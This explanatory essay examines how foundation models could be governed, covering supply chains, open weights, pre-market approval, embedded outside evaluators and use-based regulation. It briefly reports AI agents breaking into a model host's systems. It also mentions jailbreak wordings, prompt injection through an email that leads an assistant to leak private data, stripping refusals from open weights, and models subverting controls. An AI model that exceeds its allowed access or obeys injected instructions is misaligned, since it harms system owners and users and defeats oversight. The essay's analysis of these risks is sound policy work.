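# Why foundation models are hard to govern: generality, capability jumps, fine-tuning and wide access

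## What foundation models are and how they reach their users

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that one organisation trains on very broad data and that many others can then adapt to their own tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many of those that produce images, speech or computer code. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a group of more than a hundred people centred on Stanford University, coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base on which others build. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same methods work on images and protein sequences, and "general-purpose model" because they thought it left out the need for adaptation. The EU's AI Act later used a very similar term, "general-purpose AI model",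 for roughly the same thing.

Most earlier AI software did one job. The developer of a program that reads mammograms, for example, trains it on breast X-rays that radiologists have marked. The program estimates how likely a tumour is, and a hospital that buys it cannot use it to write letters. Anyone who wants to know whether it is safe can check how many tumours it misses and how many healthy women it flags. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) makes the same contrast using a bank's model for predicting which borrowers will default, which could not also serve as a chatbot for the bank's customers. The institute argues that the benefits and possible harms of a foundation model are harder to foresee.

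### From raw text to a working product

A foundation model gets most of its abilities in pre-training. The developer takes a very large amount of text (or images, or both), hides a piece of it and has the model guess the missing piece. BERT, an early Google model, filled in words missing from sentences, while OpenAI's GPT models predict the next word. After each batch of guesses, the training program compares them with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answers slightly more likely. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the answers come from the data itself and nobody has to label them. This makes it practical to train on much more data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the cost of labelling had put a practical limit on earlier methods.

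The easiest way to adapt a foundation model is with a prompt, a plain-language description of the task that goes in with each request, which doesn't change the model itself. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, could take on new tasks this way, although Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would.

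Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training, usually on a much smaller dataset, to change how the model behaves. Full fine-tuning changes every weight (IEEE, *Foundation models*). Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pre-training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which it typically cost less than 1% as much.

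Scaffolding is ordinary software written around a model. It might send the model's output to a search engine and feed the results back in, store notes from one session to the next, or run several copies of the model and pass work between them. An "agent" that repairs a computer program by itself is a model plus scaffolding. Williams and colleagues count scaffolding as a modification even though it leaves the weights unchanged. They define a downstream developer broadly, as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that somebody else developed. The upstream developer is the organisation that trained the original model.

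### A clinic's chatbot

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions outside opening hours, such as whether a rash needs an appointment, whether to eat before a blood test, or how far apart to take two doses of a medicine. The clinic has no programmers, so it hires a firm of six people. The firm can't afford to train a foundation model, so it downloads one that a large laboratory has published. It fine-tunes the model on a few thousand questions and answers that the clinic's nurses have checked. It writes a prompt with instructions to stay on medical topics and to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. It also writes scaffolding that looks up the clinic's opening hours and its list of medicines.

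The clinic and the firm are imaginary, but people do fine-tune foundation models for medicine. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama model. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers in Lausanne have built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, and that clinical trials are being prepared in Switzerland and Tanzania.

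Many people make decisions about the clinic's chatbot before any patient uses it. The list of actors below is slightly adapted from Srikumar and colleagues and from Williams and colleagues.

| Actor | Real examples | Decisions in the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supplier | Nvidia, Amazon Web Services | Whom to sell chips or rent computers to |
| Data supplier | Common Crawl, Scale AI | Which web pages to collect, old medical forums included |
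| Upstream developer | Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | What to filter out of the data, which requests the model should refuse, what to test, whether to publish the weights |
| Host | Hugging Face, GitHub | Whether to carry the model, and on what grounds to remove it |
| Downstream developer | The makers of Meditron; here, the small firm | Which model to start from, what to fine-tune it on, the prompt, the scaffolding, further tests |
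| Deployer | Duolingo, Khan Academy; here, the clinic | Whether to offer the chatbot to patients, for which questions, and whether a nurse reads the conversations |
| User | Here, a patient or parent | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer |
| Affected person | Here, perhaps the parent's child | None |

The person who uses a model may not be the person its output affects. When a mother asks a model about fever medicine for her two-year-old, she is the user, but the child takes the medicine and has no say at any stage.

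Real supply chains are less orderly than this. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models, sells access to them and runs a store for products built on them. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, for $12.93 billion, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. Nvidia would then both supply the hardware and host the models. Steps can also repeat or drop out. The clinic might have skipped the firm and put a ready-made chatbot on its site with a two-line prompt.

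If the chatbot gives that mother a dose meant for a ten-year-old, the error may go back to a web page that the data supplier collected years earlier. The upstream developer may have tested the model's medical answers for adults only. Perhaps the nurses' examples contained nothing about toddlers, the look-up returned the wrong line of the medicines list, or the clinic stopped reading the conversations in its second month. Any of these could explain the error, alone or in combination. Srikumar and colleagues point to research suggesting that in chains this complex, a problem can go unaddressed because no actor takes responsibility for it. Williams and colleagues observe that a downstream developer may know too little about how the original model was developed to spot a risk in it, while the upstream developer is unlikely to foresee every change that others will make.

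### What each form of access lets the next actor change

How much the firm can alter depends on how it gets hold of the model.

With API access, the model stays on a provider's computers, and the firm sends it requests over the internet. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program calls on another.) The firm controls its prompt, its scaffolding and any filter it places between the model's answers and the patients, but it cannot access the weights. The provider can monitor the traffic, tighten its own safeguards, replace the model with a newer one or close the firm's account.

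Some providers also offer fine-tuning on their own computers. The firm uploads the nurses' answers, the provider runs the training, and the customised model can be reached only through the API. This lets the firm change how the model behaves without holding the weights. The provider can inspect the uploaded data, test the customised model, and switch it off later.

Open weights remove all of those checkpoints. Once the firm has downloaded the model, it can retrain it, merge it with another, remove its refusals or compress it to fit a smaller machine. Srikumar and colleagues note that many open models run on fairly cheap hardware, in ways that nobody else may be able to monitor directly. The upstream developer cannot recall the copies. A host can delete the copy on its own site, as Hugging Face did with a modified version of GLM-5.3 that broke its content policy, but anyone who has already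 downloaded the files still has them.

This has advantages for a clinic, because patients' messages need never leave the building and no supplier can suddenly change the model. Williams and colleagues add that a downstream developer that holds the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its own modifications than one that works through an API.

A model can be called "open", though, without a full account of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the full account required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. So the firm can alter every weight in its model and still have no way to check what the model learned about children's medicines.

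### How many users, how many derived models

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report from early December 2026. Three years earlier it had 100 million weekly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users a month and that Meta claimed more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025, but notes that monthly counts are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. The ChatGPT total also leaves out people who use a foundation model without opening ChatGPT, as the clinic's patients would.

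Derived models are harder to count. In early 2025 Williams and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. By late October 2026 Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960. The most popular starting point is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen in March, and 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reported that the number had passed 170,000 by the start of December. Alibaba's own figure is above 300,000. According to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, such a total can include compressed copies and mergers of several models, so not all of them are separate attempts to teach Qwen something new.

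People mostly modify models by training adapters, which takes little computing power. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset that sorts derived models by type, 94,320 of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives are adapters. Another 28,908 are fine-tuned models, and most of the rest are compressed copies.

These totals overstate how much modified models matter in daily life. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular account for almost half of all downloads. In the Mozilla survey that Tech.eu reports, only 51% of those who used open models had put them into production. But a public site shows only what people choose to upload. The clinic's chatbot would appear in none of these figures if the firm kept it on its own machines, and nobody knows how many such private models exist.

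### The question in dispute

A regulator could treat the clinic's chatbot like the mammogram reader by testing the finished product with the questions patients ask and holding the clinic or the firm responsible for the results. This approach has much in its favor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is easier to reason about a specific system's effects on specific users than about a model that might end up in many unforeseen systems. They also allow that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if whoever builds the product takes the right precautions.

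Yet the same paper warns that adapted models inherit the flaws of the model beneath them. If the dosing error is in the original weights, testing the clinic's chatbot would at best reveal it in one product, when hundreds of other firms have downloaded the same weights. The clinic could withdraw its own product, but it could do nothing about the others and might not even know they existed. Those who want oversight of the model itself cite cases like this one, along with the models' generality, their fast and sometimes unpredictable gains in capability, how easily others can modify them, and how many people have access to them. The dispute is over which of these properties, if any, make rules aimed at the final product insufficient.

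## The case for checking the model before release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the riskiest medical devices off the market until their makers have produced evidence that the devices are safe and that they work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, examines whether a regulator could do the same for foundation models. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts from industry, universities, think tanks and government. It concludes, with qualifications, that a developer should have to convince a regulator to approve a foundation model before releasing it widely, a rule known as pre-market approval.

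Stein and Dunlop argue that four features of foundation models could greatly increase harms that software was causing long before ChatGPT, such as discrimination and the spread of false claims. A general model can go wrong in many kinds of task. When many products run on one model, a single fault can appear in all of them. A model's abilities sometimes jump in ways its developer did not predict, which makes harm harder to foresee, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. And when almost anyone can use a model, its dangerous abilities are available to far more people than a few specialists.

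The main reason to check the model before release is that many products depend on the same weights. A regulator could deal with generality alone by examining each product in turn, but that would not fix a fault in the shared weights.

### Where a risk starts and where it escapes control

Stein and Dunlop distinguish risk origination, the point in the supply chain where a risk first arises, from risk proliferation, the point where it spreads beyond control. A good approval gate falls between the two, when someone can see the risk and still stop it.

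Their example is an imaginary program that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. The risk begins while the developer designs and trains the program, and it spreads when hospitals buy it. Before any sale, the developer runs trials at 15 sites with 50 patients each, aiming for 98% accuracy, and the FDA reviews the results.

Either point is much harder to locate with a foundation model. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists several possible sources of a model's racial stereotypes: the training data, the way the developer cleaned it, the weights, the choice of who may use the model, and the prompts that users may enter. A regulator would need a series of bias checks along the chain, and would have to require both the data supplier and the developer to look for known problems.

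By 2023, people were reportedly using GPT-4 to write code for phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords and other personal details. Stein and Dunlop ask where this risk originated and how it spread, but leave both questions open. It may have originated in training, when the model acquired its general ability to write code, or only after release, when OpenAI's safeguards let such requests through. It could have spread through the ChatGPT website, the API, products built on the model or a leak.

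Both examples show why a regulator can't leave everything to the firms that build products. By the time one firm notices a fault, others may have been selling products with the same fault for months. Stein and Dunlop therefore want regulators to deal with risks at the model level when they cut across many uses, and at the product level when they depend on the setting. The clinic's dosing error could belong in either group, depending on whether it came from the original weights or from the firm's list of medicines. Neither example shows that a check before release would have caught the problem, however. The code behind a fake login page looks much like the code behind a real one, so a tester who found that GPT-4 could write it would have learned little about its use in crime.

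### Why rules for each sector leave a gap

A few months earlier, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had made a narrower and in some ways stronger argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They considered only "frontier AI models", meaning highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Such a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or escape human control. They did not think any model released by then had reached this point. Their proposal would apply to only a small number of models at any one time, and it does not cover harms such as stereotypes or wrong doses of fever medicine.

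The case rests on three problems. The first, the *unexpected capabilities problem*, is that a dangerous ability can appear without anyone noticing. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but a particular skill, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. No developer can test for every skill a general model might have, and users continue to discover things after release. They found, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at many problems. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user noticed that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

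The *deployment safety problem* is that developers can't reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the owner's private data to a stranger. Sometimes nothing in a request shows whether its purpose is harmful, since an advertising agency and a propagandist may ask for exactly the same paragraph.

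The *proliferation problem* is that models spread. Training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Even without a leak, other groups commonly matched a new result within a year or two. About two years after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, researchers published an open equivalent.

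Each problem makes the others worse. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model that, unknown to anyone, can guide an amateur through making a toxin. The developer teaches the model to refuse requests about every danger on its list, but this one isn't on the list. Half a year after release, a user connects the model to a chemistry program, which reveals the ability. If the model is available only through an API, the provider can add a filter, though determined users will look for ways around it. If the weights are public, people can remove whatever refusals the model had, and the developer learns too late that it should never have published the weights. Meanwhile, thousands of people are fine-tuning their copies and attaching new tools, and some will discover further abilities that the developer never hears about.

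A health regulator can inspect a clinic and a financial regulator can inspect a bank, but neither oversees an amateur with a toxin. Anderljung and colleagues think sector rules are valuable, but work best on users who are easy to identify, in a fairly small number of sensitive industries. Criminals and hostile governments will not ask a regulator for permission to use a model. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it to any sector. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators need to act during development, at release and afterwards.

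This reasoning is also a problem for checking a model before release. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. If he is right, no test beforehand will find everything. Two proposals respond to this by making release gradual. Stein and Dunlop suggest starting with a small number of vetted researchers, and Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat a light version of the risk assessment about every three months. Both proposals depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, because once people have downloaded them, the developer can't restrict access or withdraw the model.

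*Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, of whom two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Strict licensing could protect such companies from smaller rivals. The paper acknowledges this danger, along with the risk that regulators who depend on industry expertise will serve the industry. These concerns are a good reason to look closely at who would set the standards, though they don't refute the argument about toxins.

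### What regulators would require

The measures below come mostly from the sixteen recommendations in *Safe before sale*. Anderljung and colleagues propose close relatives of several of them.

| Measure | FDA practice it follows | What it would mean for the clinic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Makers consult the FDA early in development | The laboratory informs a regulator before it trains the original model |
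| Third-party audits | Independent contractors carry out clinical studies | Outsiders test the model before the small firm can download it |
| Approval gate | The FDA approves high-risk devices before sale | The laboratory can't publish the weights until a regulator accepts its evidence |
| Declared plans for modification | Makers file a plan for later software changes | The laboratory and the firm record the fine-tuning they expect, and a larger change leads to new tests |
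| Incident reports | Makers report harm to patients | The clinic reports the wrong dose, so that other clinics can check for the same fault |
| Recall | The FDA and makers withdraw defective products | The laboratory retires the model and hosts take down their copies |

The approval gate would change the developer's position the most. Without one, the public has to show that a model is dangerous. For example, Dunlop told Hendrix (2023) in *An FDA for AI?* that the UK's AI Safety Institute had secured early access to new models but still had to find the risks itself. Under an approval rule, the developer must produce evidence that a model is safe, and if nobody knows whether it is, it can't be released.

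In 2023 there was no agreed standard for how much evidence was enough to approve a model, as Stein and Dunlop acknowledge. They would start with a light approval process, where developers submit documentation and the results of exploratory tests. The regulator would learn from each application and set firm requirements later. A product for a high-risk use, such as medicine or the power grid, would also need approval from that sector's regulator. They leave open whether the strictest process should apply to every foundation model or only to the most capable ones.

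Anderljung and colleagues are more specific about how a developer should act on an assessment. The developer could release a model freely if severe harm were extremely unlikely even after others had enhanced it. If the results were unclear, the developer might have to keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch for problems for perhaps a year. If a model had some dangerous uses and many good ones, the developer could release it with identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If nobody could control a severe risk, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

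The paper proposes requiring a government licence only where the evidence points to large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the models of 2023 might be too burdensome for the risk involved. Its simplest suggestion for deciding which models to regulate is a threshold of training compute, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year. Someone could also download an open model trained with slightly less compute and train it further until it crossed the threshold. To deal with this, the paper suggests some minimal requirements for open models that used a tenth or a hundredth as much compute as the threshold.

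### What the comparison with medical devices supports

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, and Class III contains those that could cause the most serious harm, such as devices that keep a patient alive. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous. Because these models are also used throughout the economy, Stein and Dunlop expect them to pose wider risks to society than any single device could.

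The comparison with the FDA is good evidence that a public agency can judge products it does not fully understand. Doctors often can't explain exactly how a drug works in the body, but the FDA can still weigh its effects. Congress gave the agency the power to review new drugs in 1938, a year after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. By 2023 the FDA had around 18,000 staff and a budget of about $8 billion, roughly half of it from fees that companies must pay. Stein and Dunlop would like governments to build a similar capacity for AI without waiting for deaths to prompt them.

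The comparison provides much less evidence about how dangerous foundation models are. For that, the paper relies on its interviews and on other people's warnings, and it acknowledges that methods for estimating the risks are poor or missing. A maker of heart stents can count how many patients later have a heart attack, but there is no such number for a program that both writes letters and debugs software. Medical devices also harm the public only once they are distributed, which gives the FDA an obvious moment to step in. A laboratory, however, may have a dangerous model running on its own computers long before it sells anything.

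The FDA is also less strict with software than the comparison suggests. Only about 2% of medical software falls into Class III. The agency allows software onto the market with more uncertainty than it would accept for a drug, then continues to monitor it. This could be an argument for better monitoring after release and fairly modest checks before it.

Stein and Dunlop concede that the FDA concentrates on threats to life and is weaker on harms that fall on whole groups. They cite an algorithm that underestimated the medical needs of Black patients because its designers used past healthcare spending to measure need. They also concede that the FDA relies on the industry for expertise. About a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and the agency regularly waived the rule that should have excluded them.

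Cost is also a concern. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford. When Hendrix raised this, Stein cited a calculation that complying with the EU's rules for the most powerful models would cost less than 2%, apparently of what it costs to build one, though he added that those rules were lighter than his own proposal. Dunlop pointed out that the price of training already keeps most firms out. Both answers are reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but they don't help the clinic's six-person contractor if its fine-tuned model needs approval too. For firms like that, Stein and Dunlop point to the European Medicines Agency, which gives small companies advice and lower fees. Its approval rate for their applications rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020.

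They also acknowledge that they spoke to few people, many of whom may have favoured the FDA's approach from the start. They recommend that developers withdraw harmful models, but list as an open question whether anyone can recall a foundation model at all. This gap is serious because the FDA relies on recalls when it has approved something it shouldn't have.

### Can a regulator approve something that keeps changing?

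Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a well-known history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the idea more critically in a 2024 paper also called *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version of it would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define and many of the possible harms can't be given a sensible probability. Risks can also spread from one place to another, and many organisations are involved with a model over its lifetime.

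The clinic's chatbot shows why the product is hard to define. Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial. By contrast, the chatbot consists of downloaded weights, the firm's fine-tuning, a prompt and a look-up program, and the firm could change any of them at any time. If a regulator approves only the original weights, its evidence may be of little use in judging the chatbot, but if it has to approve every altered version, it will receive more applications than it can review.

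The FDA has dealt with a milder form of this problem. A maker of medical software can file a plan describing the changes it expects to make and then make them without asking again, but a new use still needs new approval. Stein and Dunlop would apply the same idea to foundation models. A substantial change not covered by the plan would lead to an external audit or to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

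The FDA's record also shows how such checks can weaken. Some devices qualify for a faster review because they resemble one already on the market. Researchers have found chains of devices, each similar to the one before, that drifted away from the use the FDA originally approved. Models could easily drift in the same way when people fine-tune copies that have already been fine-tuned.

How well the reply works depends on who holds the weights. A provider that offers its model through an API can see many of its customers' changes and refuse changes it never declared. Somebody who downloads the weights has made no promises to the regulator and may live in another country. Governing open-weight models therefore depends almost entirely on the test before release, which has to cover what other people could turn the model into. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues want assessors to assume substantial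 enhancement when deciding whether to clear a model for unrestricted release. This standard is right but very demanding, because people will invent some of those enhancements after the assessment is over.

Carpenter and Ezell do not permanently rule out requiring approval before release. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles. Their position is fairly close to Stein and Dunlop's proposal for a light gate that grows stricter over time, and the remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about order. Stein and Dunlop would set up the gate now and let the regulator learn by running it, while Carpenter and Ezell would learn more from other rules first. A regulator can begin collecting evidence without a pass mark, but refusing a release without one is much harder to defend.

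### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of these measures exist as of late 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks and report serious incidents, but neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a foundation model. Outside audits have developed the furthest, through agreements between companies and evaluators.

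Until recently, the agreements that outside evaluators signed with AI companies left the evaluators little freedom. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Earlier in the year, METR ran a broader exercise on the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

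In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that includes independent assessment.

Anthropic was the first to host evaluators this way, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's permission. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks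 the redactions went too far. The team cannot see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or, in general, details of the models' architecture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, each given a narrower task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look at alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

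Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

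These arrangements start earlier in development than a test just before release. The need for this became clear in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model host. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in saying this, but it is right that a check made only at release does nothing about a model that causes damage while its developer is still working on it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested licensing development as well as release, partly because companies use models internally first.

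Access also does little good without enough people and time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the break-in had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Stein and Dunlop's proposal would need that kind of investigation for every important model, which helps explain why they want a regulator with a budget like those of aviation or nuclear regulators.

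The harshest objection is that outside evaluators lack authority over the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because its staff have close social ties to the people they assess and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its examiners. Even if METR published a report calling a new model dangerous, Anthropic would still be free to release the model the next day.

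## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Approval gates and outside evaluations depend on experts being able to judge a model before they know how people will use it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is usually impossible. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that questions about safety rarely make sense without specifying who is using the model, where and for what. On this view, the law should regulate products and people's conduct, because a regulator can judge little from a model's weights alone.

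### One output, two purposes

Advocates of regulating uses give phishing as their main example. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open the attached schedule. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never processes, and the text it wrote is harmless. A developer could stop a model from writing such messages only by stopping it from writing emails, which would also take the tool away from honest marketing departments. Better safeguards wouldn't solve this. A developer may be able to fix a weakness that lets users bypass a model's refusals, but the phisher doesn't need such a weakness because he only asks for a polite email.

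Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary ones about laboratory work. They wrote in 2024 that the information was already online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive and spreading the pathogen. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

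They allow a few exceptions. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to make one. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person agreed. In their correction, they add that many developers make their models refuse all nudity anyway, and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

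That correction is a large concession. If a blanket refusal is sometimes justified, the decision depends on how much honest use it would prevent, which varies from one ability to the next. Refusing to help make a particular virus more contagious, for example, would affect very few honest users. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

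How much context a model has also depends on how much of the work it does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor place the harm in the attacker's own code, which splits an attack into innocent-looking steps such as searching social media and drafting a message. An AI agent that carried out the whole attack would have access to all the steps and might refuse. But the attacker could still divide the work among several models. A model with enough information about its users to judge their motives would also hold a lot of personal data that someone could steal.

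This argument doesn't cover the clinic's wrong dose of fever medicine, because nobody intended harm. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude cases where people rely on a flawed model for medical or legal advice, and accept that studying the model makes sense in those cases. Regulating the clinic's product therefore needs a different justification.

### Testing a product with a stated purpose

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, brought together doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, journalists and former officials to discuss the FDA. Its memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* (2024), concludes that the agency's methods carry over most directly to finished applications, because a regulator can check whether they are safe and whether they work. For a foundation model, listing all the possible harms in advance may be intractable. The participants didn't agree on everything,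 and the memo doesn't attribute findings to individuals.

Before a drug trial, the FDA and the manufacturer agree on an endpoint, a measurable outcome that will decide whether the drug has worked. For a cancer drug, it might be a smaller tumour, which doctors can measure long before they know whether the patient is in remission. The agency then weighs the benefit against the side effects. But an endpoint is defined by the disease the drug is meant to treat, and a foundation model has nothing comparable. *Lessons from the FDA Model* notes that the model's maker also rarely makes a specific, testable claim about it.

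The clinic's chatbot does have a purpose, so a health regulator could require a trial before patients use it. The regulator and the firm might agree to measure how often the chatbot gives the right dose for a child's age and weight, how often it sends people with chest pain to the emergency number, and how often its advice about rashes matches a nurse's. If the trial included enough questions about toddlers, it would catch the chatbot giving a toddler the dose meant for a ten-year-old. It would catch this error whether it came from the original weights, the nurses' examples or the look-up program, because the trial would test the answers patients receive from the whole product. The regulator could also check whether the chatbot helps patients more than a recorded message giving the clinic's opening hours, which red teaming would not show because it looks only for faults.

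After the launch, the regulator could require the clinic to report wrong doses and could check whether anyone still reads the conversations. It might then notice that the clinic had stopped reading them in the second month.

The trial would be much less useful for finding the cause, because the regulator would need to know what went into the original model, and the clinic can't tell it. The AI Now Institute accepts this and wants developers of base models to document them, including the training data, as a minimum condition for testing the products built on top. Similarly, the FDA is strictest about finished medicines but also regulates some suppliers of ingredients, as the institute explains in a longer analysis. So even a system that tests products would place some duties on the laboratory that trained the model.

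### How far existing law already reaches

Regulators can build on existing rules. Years before ChatGPT, US agencies were applying their ordinary rules to software that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home or public benefits, according to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025). HIPAA, the US health privacy law, predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but has shaped how AI tools handle patients' data, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out. Narayanan and Kapoor add that aviation regulators held AI to the safety standards they already had. Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its more careful rival Waymo when it lost its licence.

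General laws can also apply to AI. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law. She says that several judges have let such cases against AI companies go forward at the initial stage. Congress can also ban specific conduct, as it did in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including those made with AI.

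Much of this law applies only after someone has been harmed. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (Homeland Security Newswire, *How Should AI Be Regulated*). The AI Now Institute notes that enforcement often begins with a journalist, a whistleblower or an outside researcher, so victims who attract publicity are more likely to get redress. It is also difficult to prove which part of an AI system caused a harm, and regulators often don't know where AI is in use.

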